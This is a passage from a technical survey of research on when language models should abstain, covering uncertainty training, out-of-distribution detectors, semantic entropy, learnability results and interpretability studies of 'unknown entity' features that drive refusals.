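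| Model trained | Source of the examples | Share of TriviaQA questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Itself | about 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 16.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Itself | about 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | 0.3% |

A model learned to abstain almost as well from the examples of a smaller model in the same family as from its own, but it learned almost nothing about abstaining from another family's examples. The researchers suggest that each family represents uncertainty differently internally. Another possibility is that models in the same family tend to make similar mistakes because they learned from similar text.

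This need not conflict with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that a model trained to estimate uncertainty could also do so for other models' answers. Their estimator judged existing answers, and some answers look doubtful whichever model wrote them. Learning from another model's gaps when to abstain is a different problem, because a question that one model can't answer may be easy for another.

### The missing comparison across languages

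Arranged by distance, the experiments cluster around new question sets and new kinds of task:

| Study | Distance | Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath, Jia and Liang | New question set | One outside source | Another outside source | Share answered at 80% accuracy | 56%, compared with 48% for the model's own probabilities |
| Davidov and colleagues | New question set | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Accuracy on problems attempted | Close to training on the test set |
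| Altinisik and colleagues | New question set | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Share of answerable questions kept after refusal training | Fell from 83% to 42% |
| Kim and colleagues | New subject | Trivia and search queries | Biomedical questions | Wrong and right answers removed | 69% and 31% |
| Lin, Hilton and Evans | New kind of task | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division | Average error in stated confidence | About 19 points, worse than a constant |
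| Kadavath and colleagues | New kind of task | Trivia | Mathematics, programming and others | Ranking and calibration | Partial ranking, poor calibration |
| Kale | New kind of task | Facts, logic or mathematics | Another of the three | ECE | 56 points, compared with 19 on the same set |
| Zhang and colleagues | New kind of task | MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | Ranking and ECE | Ranking kept, ECE of 50 points |
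| Zhou and colleagues | New kind of task | Questions about dates | Common sense, exams and reading | Correct and wrong refusals | Moved together in nine of twelve comparisons |

None of these studies trains a model to express doubt in one language and tests it in another. Changing the language could interfere in two ways. The model might be able to produce a fact in English but not in Malay, so it should decline different questions in each language. Or it might detect gaps in its knowledge equally well in both languages but have learned to say "I don't know" only in response to English questions.

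A tester could separate the effect of a new subject from that of a new language by asking the same questions in English and Malay and recording which ones the model answers correctly in each language before training. If, after training, the model declines the questions it couldn't answer in English but invents answers to those it couldn't answer in Malay, the trained behaviour hasn't carried over between languages. A wrong answer to a question about the taliwi gong wouldn't by itself show which change caused the failure, because both the subject and the language are new.

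## Detecting unfamiliar questions by distance, likelihood and repeated sampling

Training a model to express uncertainty on some subjects doesn't reliably make it do so on others, so instead of retraining the model, a developer might prefer to add a detector that determines when it should abstain. Distance and likelihood detectors learn the patterns of ordinary training data and flag inputs that differ from them, while repeated sampling checks whether the model gives the same answer each time. None of these methods needs labelled examples from the missing subject, so if any of them worked on subjects the training text barely covers, developers wouldn't have to list those subjects or write examples about them.

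### Distance from the training data

A language model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers. Averaging these lists gives a single point called the text's embedding. Similar texts tend to have nearby embeddings. A distance detector measures how far a new text's embedding is from those of the training texts.

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the shape of the training data. If $\mu$ is the average training embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together, then the distance of an embedding $z$ is

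$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu).$$

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, the average is $(0, 0)$, and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{MD}(z) = \frac{z_1^2 - 1.6\,z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{0.36}.$$

The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ are the same straight-line distance from the average. But the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.4 and the second a distance of 40, because the two coordinates usually rise and fall together in the training data, and the second point breaks this pattern.

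In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) used this distance to decide when a text generator should refuse. They fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news articles. On CNN articles, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted". They also tried a relative distance, which is a text's distance from the BBC articles minus its distance from a broad collection of web text. A positive score means the text is closer to the web text than to the BBC articles.

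The table gives the chance that a document from another source gets a higher score than a BBC article, so 50% is no better than guessing. Both distances use embeddings of the summaries:

| Source of the documents | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 42.4% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| 38 news publishers | 66.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
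| Casual dialogues | 85.1% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

These figures are impressive, but they come from a model with a narrow task. "Unfamiliar" here means unlike the BBC articles used in fine-tuning, with general web text as the comparison. A chatbot's training text already includes general web text, so it is unclear what broader collection a developer could use for comparison.

The formula also treats the training data as a single cluster. If half the training texts had embeddings near $(-5, 0)$ and half near $(5, 0)$, the average would be $(0, 0)$, and a text there would have a distance of zero even though no training text was near it. *Rainproof* (2022) identifies this as the main drawback of the Mahalanobis distance for text generation, where embeddings form several clusters.

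### Why foreign data can look more likely than familiar data

A likelihood detector flags inputs to which the model assigns low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to the data it was trained on. This is surprising because a model trained to predict its data should find that data more probable than anything else, which is why likelihood seems better founded than distance.

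Glow, an image model, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It then rated typical pictures of house numbers from another set, SVHN, as vastly more likely than new photographs from CIFAR-10. The photographs scored 3.46 bits per colour value and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other types of image model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. A copy trained on house numbers, however, rated them as more likely than the photographs.

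A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet 100 heads will almost never occur, because so many sequences have about 60 heads. A detector that flagged improbable sequences would not flag 100 heads.

Something similar happens with a bell curve. Suppose a model has learned that its data has variance $\sigma^2$, and we test it on other data with the same average but variance $v$. The average log-likelihood is

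$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{v}{2\sigma^2},$$

which rises as $v$ falls. Data that stays close to the average therefore scores higher than the training data itself. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as the photographs but vary less (a variance of 49.6 compared with 61.9 in one colour channel). Using an approximation, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that for a simplified version of Glow this produces the wrong ranking whatever the model's parameters are. They could also raise a picture's likelihood just by making it greyer.

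Bland text probably has the same advantage. In the summarisation table, the perplexity column is below 50% for the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which means the model's summaries of them were usually more predictable to it than its summaries of BBC articles. The false prompt about Napoleon's email, which was more predictable to GPT-2 than the average true prompt, may be another example.

To judge whether an input is more likely to come from somewhere else, we need the ratio $p(x \mid \text{elsewhere})/p(x)$, not just $p(x)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with familiar values that follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values that follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 in either direction, and it ranks an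 unfamiliar value as stranger than a familiar one 85.5% of the time. Treating larger values as stranger gets this right 92.1% of the time, although it is a terrible model of the familiar data. But someone can choose that rule only if they already know that the unfamiliar values tend to be larger.

### Training on stand-ins for the unknown

Developers rarely know where the unfamiliar inputs will lie, but they can collect some other data and hope it is representative. This is the idea behind outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed in 2018. A classifier learns from its usual examples and also from a set of outliers, on which it should spread its probability evenly over all the classes. The training loss is

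$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'), u),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. A classifier of cats and dogs would learn to answer 50% cat and 50% dog for pictures of aeroplanes.

Li and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. It became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lost more than 10% of its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects, such as noisy images. Training it to make uncertain predictions about a wide range of pictures also made it uncertain about some it could have recognised, which resembles over-abstention.

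They also trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and an "anything else" class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often misclassified hamsters and computer mice, which are more like porcupines and keyboards.

This is close to what the pessimistic argument predicts, since the classifier learned to reject things like its examples, not unfamiliar things in general. But it had learned about only a handful of objects, whereas a pretrained language model has read about many subjects before anyone teaches it to abstain. This may be why Kim and colleagues' models could learn from trivia questions when to abstain and apply much of what they learned to biomedical questions.

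#### Warming up on random noise

If any choice of outliers is too narrow, a developer could use pure noise, which resembles nothing in particular. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, do this before the network sees any real data:

1. Generate a picture of noise by drawing each of its 3,072 values from a bell curve.
2. Pick one of the ten classes at random as its label.
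3. Train the network to predict the label, using new noise and new labels at every step.
4. Once its confidence has settled, train it on real photographs in the usual way.

The labels have nothing to do with the noise, so the network can't learn to predict them. It minimizes its average loss by giving every class a probability of 10%, for a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. If it gave one class 90% and divided the rest equally, its average loss would be about 4.1. Training on the noise therefore removes any confidence the network starts with. Cheon and Paik found that untrained networks start with quite a lot, because their random initial settings favour some classes.

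After the warm-up, confidence was close to 10% on noise and also on photographs and house numbers the network had never seen. Cheon and Paik then trained six-layer networks on 4,000 photographs. The warmed-up networks' average confidence did not differ significantly from their accuracy, whereas networks without a warm-up were clearly overconfident. The warmed-up networks were also more accurate, less confident about house numbers and better at telling them apart from photographs. The benefit was greatest for deep networks with little training data.

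These experiments used small image classifiers with two to six layers and at most 32,000 photographs. Cheon and Paik say they haven't tested the method on large language models but are confident that it would work on them. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. KAIST's press release, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, names generative AI as an application but describes no experiment on a language model.

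The method probably wouldn't help much with rare facts. A warmed-up language model would start by spreading its probability over all possible tokens. But a model that doesn't know Kalai's birthday already spreads its probability over the days of the year, and it still prints one of them. The warm-up doesn't teach it to say "I don't know" instead. Pretraining on trillions of tokens would also overwrite most of the initial state for inputs made of ordinary words, which include nearly all questions about missing facts.

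A developer can also use noise after training. In *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) attach a small extra model to a finished one and use increasingly difficult noise to teach the extra model when to be uncertain. They report better detection of unfamiliar inputs without worse performance on familiar ones. The method avoids repeating an expensive training run, but it still relies on noise to represent whatever the model doesn't know.

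### Asking the same question ten times

Repeated sampling compares a model's answers to the same question rather than examining the question itself. If a model is making up a date, it will probably make up a different one next time. But a model can also express one answer in many ways, so counting different wordings as different answers overstates its uncertainty.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, that is, answers that imply each other. In its simplest form it is

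$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of the sampled answers in group $c$. Apart from the grouping, this is the same entropy that one version of R-Tuning uses to label training questions. Here a high score makes the model abstain. Here are four imaginary sets of ten answers:

| Request | Answers | Entropy of the wording | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | "Paris" (5), "It's Paris" (3), "The capital is Paris" (2) | 1.03 | 0 |
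| How many times do mourners strike the taliwi gong? | "Seven" (4), "Three" (3), "Nine" (2), "Five" (1) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Name a city in France | "Paris" (4), "Lyon" (3), "Nice" (2), "Lille" (1) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Where was a certain basketball player born? (a small town) | "Chicago" (5), "In Chicago" (5) | 0.69 | 0 |

Semantic entropy works well on the first two requests. It ignores the different ways of saying "Paris" and shows that the model is guessing about the gong. On the third request, it would make the model abstain unnecessarily, because entropy is high both when the model doesn't know the answer and when a question has many right answers. On the fourth, it misses the error because the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, which produces the same score as repeating a right answer.

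This can happen even when the model isn't certain of the wrong city. If it gives "Chicago" a probability of 90%, all ten answers will be "Chicago" about 35% of the time. More samples make a different answer more likely to appear, but they don't help if the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 100%.

A model seems especially likely to repeat the same wrong answer on underrepresented subjects. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, it has 365 roughly equal options, so its guesses scatter, but if it doesn't know a local custom, it may give a famous one from nearby every time. The 2025 results on birthplaces, where GPT-3.5 kept defaulting to big cities, and the 2026 results on customs in MSQA both suggest this pattern, although neither study measured agreement over repeated answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement* (2026) is more direct, since it uses disagreement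 between models to find wrong answers that a model's own samples do little to reveal. That method would work for Kalai's dissertation, for which three chatbots invented three different titles, but less well for a custom if every model's training data covered the same famous one nearby.

On better-covered subjects, agreement is a good measure of confidence. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to science and mathematics questions, with ten responses to each prompt. They compared four measures of confidence:

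- the probability of being right that the model states when asked;
- the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false;
- a score that combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens;
- the share of its sampled responses that reach the same answer.

Only agreement between repeated samples was well calibrated. Stated probabilities clustered around a few high values and, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, did not correlate with accuracy. In a separate multiple-choice test, many of these models put nearly all their probability on one option whatever the question, so token probabilities gave little warning either.

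But the questions came from exams and textbooks, where a model that gives the same answer ten times has usually learned it. That condition is the one most likely to fail for questions about a Murut funeral. Müller and colleagues' result shows that full agreement can be trustworthy on average for exam and textbook questions, but a developer who used the same scale for questions about local customs could badly overestimate the model's accuracy.

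### When a detector can be learned at all

Better detectors might overcome some of these failures, so it is worth asking whether any detector could succeed when it sees only familiar data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a paper they published in 2022, study this question mathematically. They call detection learnable for a family of possible situations $D$ if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

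$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\Bigr] \le \epsilon(n)$$

in every one of them, where $S$ is a sample of $n$ familiar examples, $R_D$ is the average loss on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the infimum is over the detectors $h$ the algorithm may choose, and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. With enough familiar examples, the algorithm must do nearly as well as the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

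Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap without restriction. Suppose some familiar questions are short. If all the unfamiliar questions are long, a detector should accept short ones. If most of the short questions users ask are unfamiliar, it should reject them. The training sample contains only familiar questions, so it looks the same in both cases, and no algorithm can use it to determine which detector to choose.

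Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible to learn, even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Detectors can learn to recognize some unfamiliar inputs, including images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They first disprove one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures by showing that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap and there is no preset limit on how many examples the algorithm may take before it stops. But they show that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from all the familiar ones. Their algorithm accepts anything within $\tau$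 of a training example and flags everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the familiar data also fits within a region of known size, the number of examples needed can be bounded in advance.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on image benchmarks because those benchmarks happen to have gaps like this. There is no reason to expect such a gap for facts. The training text may contain the answer to "When did the school in Newtown open?" for one Newtown but not for another, even though the wording of the question can be identical.

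### Ordinary questions with missing answers

Suppose a user asks when the school opened in a village that nobody has ever written about. The model has read thousands of sentences about when village schools opened. The question's embedding lies among theirs and its likelihood is normal, and the only thing missing is the year. The village's name may be unusual, but so are the names of many villages the model does know about. Other inputs are unusual but easy:

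| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary question** | Where was Dante born? | When did the school in an unrecorded village open? |
| **Unusual question** | The question about Dante, written in rhyming slang | A question in a script the model has barely seen |

A detector of unusual inputs separates unusual questions from ordinary ones, whereas abstention should depend on whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong. How much this matters depends on how many of the errors are on ordinary questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, of which 100 are unusual, and gets 70 of those and 720 of the 900 ordinary ones right. If a detector identified the unusual questions perfectly and the model abstained on all of them, it would avoid 30 of its 210 errors but lose 70 right answers. Its accuracy on the remaining questions would be 80%, up from 79%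 overall.

Some of Ren and colleagues' results show the mismatch. They also trained a model to translate from English to French and tested their detectors on legal texts. None of the detectors identified these as coming from a different source, and relative distance did worse than chance. Yet the model translated the legal texts better than any other outside texts, probably because they shared so much vocabulary with its training data. Flagging them would therefore have been a mistake, even though the detectors' task was to identify outside texts.

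Human raters scored a small sample of the summaries for quality. Across all sources, relative distance predicted these ratings better than perplexity did, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.30, and adding the two scores' percentile ranks raised the correlation to 0.42. Among BBC articles alone, the correlation was only 0.05 for relative distance and 0.26 for perplexity. Distance helped identify which kinds of document the model would summarise badly, but it hardly helped find the bad summaries of ordinary documents, which is the harder problem and the more relevant one for a question about an unrecorded village.

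Li and colleagues attribute such failures to models learning the features that help with their training task, which may not separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Dogs share the features that separate cats from trucks, so their embeddings overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance identified the dogs barely better than chance (53.7%). Similarly, a language model can predict most sentences about village schools without representing which villages appeared in its training data, although its activations may contain more of this information than a distance measure detects.

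Increasing scale helps, but only slowly. Even for the largest image model that Li and colleagues tested, which had learned from internet-scale data, a classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images couldn't completely separate them on the hardest test. They found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 96.3%, but it was usually just as confident on two other sets of sentence pairs. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs also accepted over 90% of the unfamiliar ones. One of those sets, SNLI, uses the same kind of task as the training data, so much of the model's confidence there may have been justified.

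Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology*, also argue that a detector should predict errors rather than unfamiliarity. They studied models that generate images of stained tissue from unstained samples and sometimes add structures that aren't there. The models stained many unfamiliar samples well and some familiar ones badly. The researchers still measured how far a new sample was from its nearest neighbours in the training data, but first removed the training samples that the model had stained worst.

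A developer could do the same with a language model by comparing each new question with questions the model had answered correctly. This requires an answer key, as does training probes on a model's activations, but distance detectors were supposed to work without one.

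## What a model's internal activations show about missing knowledge

A language model can learn to express uncertainty whenever it lacks knowledge only if something inside it differs between questions it can and can't answer. Distance detectors look for this difference by measuring how unusual a question is, but that measure often misses it. Other researchers have looked in the model's activations and found a clear signal for unfamiliar names but a much weaker one for missing facts.

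### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest tool is a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations, like the one An and colleagues used to locate the gray zone. If a probe works on questions it wasn't trained on, the activations must contain relevant information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

To separate cause from correlation, researchers change the activations and check whether the answers change too, which they call steering. They need a direction in which to push, and one way to find it is with a sparse autoencoder. This is a program that approximates an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a very long list:

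$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the fixed direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training pushes most of the $a_j$ to zero, which tends to leave features that a person can interpret. To steer a model with a feature, researchers replace $x$ with $x + \alpha d_j$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They usually compare the result with equally strong steering along random features, because any large change might disrupt the model.

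### A signal for unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such features in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed each one as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between, then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name.

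A feature's score was the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known names. A feature active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 85 points for players. It might score only 10 for songs, so the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories. The top feature was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". A second feature, which they found the same way for known names, was active on LeBron James, San Francisco and "12 Angry Men".

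The researchers found these features in models that had been pretrained but not yet post-trained. Pretraining alone had therefore produced a signal of unfamiliarity that works across several kinds of subject, which the general-rule reply requires. The unknown-name features were also more active, and the known-name features less active, on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the smaller model while it answered questions about unknown things. Raising the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time in all four categories, and could also make it refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Raising the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown after first declining to answer. The effects were similar but weaker in the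 larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

These pushes were about twice the size of the model's normal activations, so on their own they show only that a strong enough signal can cause a refusal. The researchers also altered the model's parameters so that it could no longer produce any activation along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the feature contributes to ordinary refusals, because the change removes something the model normally uses.

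Gemma learned to refuse during post-training, in which its developers included examples that encourage refusals. Yet a direction from the pretrained model controls these refusals. Post-training probably attached refusal to a detector of missing knowledge that pretraining had already formed, rather than building a new one. If so, examples about a few subjects could affect many others, because they would all connect the same signal to the same response. This could also explain how Kang and colleagues' fallback response works.

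The signal may form during pretraining because it helps control how a model retrieves facts. When Gemma answers a question about a film, certain later components attend to the film's name and carry facts about it to the answer. These components attend less to unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, and raising the known-name feature increased it.

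The signal has less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. The smaller Gemma model leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew a particular player or song, even for unknown names. Steering shifted these answers only modestly.

### A default refusal that recognition switches off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older chat model. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. If the question names something the model recognises, "known entity" features suppress them and the model answers. The model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it doesn't recognise the name and the default features stay active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features,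 the model said that Batkin plays chess.

The default depends on the model acting as an assistant. When the researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport as plain text rather than in a chat, it answered pickleball.

Refusing by default would help a model with subjects nobody has listed. A model that answers by default needs a sign of ignorance for every subject it lacks, whereas one that refuses by default only needs a sign that it has knowledge. An entirely unfamiliar subject should produce no such sign, so the model would decline without having seen any examples of uncertainty about it. But the default protects users only if recognising a name means having the answer. The researchers traced a case where it didn't:

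1. **A familiar name.** A user asks for a paper written by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name activates several of the features that Michael Jordan's does, though less strongly.
2. **A missing fact.** The model doesn't know the title of any paper he wrote.
3. **The default switched off.** The known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features anyway, because they respond to his name.
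4. **An invented answer.** The model names a famous paper on image recognition. It is from Karpathy's field, but he didn't write it.

When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. Without any intervention, it gave a false answer about the more familiar person but refused to answer about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

This work examines a few prompts in detail and doesn't measure how often such errors happen. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

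### Predicting what a larger model knows

Names are only one place where a model can lack knowledge. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for a signal that works at any point in ordinary text and separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Nobody can label millions of tokens by hand, so they used a larger model to make the labels:

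1. Give a small model and a large one, such as LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B, the same text, which neither saw in training.
2. Find the positions where the small model is unsure of the next token.
3. Label the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model is almost certain of the next token, and aleatoric if the large model is unsure as well.
4. Train a probe to predict these labels from the small model's activations alone.

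A large model should be almost certain that "Sweden" comes next after "Vänern is the largest lake in", so a small model's uncertainty there is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge. Both models should be uncertain after "Vänern is", because many continuations are valid.

A probe could do well here without detecting missing knowledge, because large models tend to be unsure in the same places as small ones. The researchers therefore trained each probe only on positions where the small model was about equally unsure. They also balanced the two labels after each preceding token, because some tokens, such as a full stop, usually make the next word hard to predict.

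In comparisons between an epistemic position and an aleatoric one, the probes still scored the right label higher more than 90% of the time. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles scored above 80% on computer code, and they also worked on forum posts and on European Parliament proceedings in several languages. Code differs from an encyclopedia much more than one trivia quiz differs from another, so this is good evidence for a signal that doesn't depend on the subject.

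But the labels fail on facts that both models lack. If neither model has learned how many times mourners strike the taliwi gong, both will make uncertain predictions, and the method will label the small model's uncertainty aleatoric. This trains the probe to treat a missing fact like a free choice of wording. The probe predicts whether a larger model would be certain, so it is useful only for subjects that the larger model covers. The labels also leave out every position where the small model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence. Ahdritz and colleagues add that their probes still miss too many cases for practical use on realistic text, where the two kinds of uncertainty are not equally common.

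Their second method doesn't need a larger model. It shows the model one of its own guesses, as if another document had stated it, and then repeats the question. In their illustration, a model first gives Sweden and Norway a 40% chance each of containing the lake Vänern, and "Europe" the remaining 20%. After reading that the lake is in Sweden, it gives Sweden 90%, and the entropy of its prediction falls from 1.05 to 0.39. If the question is instead what Sweden has that is beautiful, reading that it has beautiful landscapes should change the prediction much less, because Sweden can have beautiful lakes too.

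A model can classify a question as having one fixed answer without having learned that answer, so this method could in principle work for the gong. In tests with LLaMA models, the method ranked 70% of pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for the model's entropy alone. It failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat whatever text they had just been given.

### From a signal to an admission

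A signal of missing knowledge in a model's activations doesn't help users unless it affects the answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category contained 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. In every model, a probe could separate the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly before the model produced any words. Yet 2,520 answers to questions about the athletes included only two refusals and one hedged answer, even though two-thirds of the athletes were obscure or invented.

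*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* suggests that different expressions of uncertainty share some of the same internal machinery. In it, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the reader learns that it isn't in the white one. The model should say that the pencil might be in the blue box, but sometimes it said that it was. The researchers identified 20 features that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the model towards words such as "might", then boosted them on the stories it had got wrong:

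| How the model had to express uncertainty | Errors before boosting | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A confidence score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Suppressing the same features on stories where the model had hedged correctly removed the hedging completely. Suppressing 20 features associated with certainty had no effect. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that this model makes confident statements by default and hedges only when a few features override that default. They also report signs that the features work in other languages, which is encouraging because little is known about whether trained uncertainty carries over between languages. The features chosen for "might" also affected "I don't know", so training one expression could plausibly strengthen the other. The numerical score hardly changed because the model was already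 almost certain to give a 5.

These experiments study how a model expresses uncertainty, not how it detects missing knowledge, because each story makes clear what information is missing and no fact from the training data would help.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) has the same limitation. It tested models that take video as input on 1,404 pairs of physics questions, with one answerable and one unanswerable question in each pair. In half the pairs the video hides or cuts off the outcome, and in the other half the question itself has no answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 30% of the unanswerable versions when its prompt didn't mention abstaining, and on 83% when instructed to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Its unnecessary abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. The model could evidently recognise many of the unanswerable questions but usually didn't say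 so unless prompted.

Probes on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, could tell answerable from unanswerable versions with a ranking score of up to 91%, even on kinds of scene they hadn't been trained on. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer using the test results. Steering a single layer could also induce or suppress abstention. Yet the prompt that worked well on Gemini raised this model's abstention rate only from 28% to 39%, while its unnecessary abstentions rose from about 1% to 9%. So even when a probe can detect a signal, it may be hard to bring out with a prompt.

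Pretraining does teach models one response to a lack of information, but it isn't hedging. Liu and colleagues, who found that models lean towards common words when they have little context, traced this habit to a single direction in the parameters that turn activations into word probabilities. The probability of a word $w$ is approximately proportional to

$$p_{\text{common}}(w)^{\lambda}\,L(w),$$

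where $p_{\text{common}}(w)$ is how often the word appears in text overall, $L(w)$ is how well it fits the context, and $\lambda$ is how far the activations point along this direction. Suppose two words fit equally well and one is 100 times as common. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the model favours the common word by 10 to 1, and at $\lambda = 0$ it has no preference.

The direction is absent from untrained models and appears early in training. In coherent text, $\lambda$ falls as a passage continues, but it jumps when the researchers splice in an unrelated article. $\lambda$ therefore measures how much information the context gives about the next word. A clearly worded question about a missing fact might not raise $\lambda$, and if it did, the model would lean towards a common answer rather than an admission of ignorance.

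### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

Recognition and factual knowledge can develop at very different rates. In the Polish models, recognition of famous names was already near its maximum in the smallest model. But the number of famous athletes that a model could reliably describe in one sentence depended heavily on its size:

| Parameters | Athletes described correctly out of 42, strict grading | Lenient grading |
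|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

Strict grading failed some answers only because they were cut off, so the lenient figures are probably fairer. Even under lenient grading, the smallest model recognised nearly all of these athletes but could reliably describe only one in seven. In many of its errors, it identified the athlete correctly but invented achievements.

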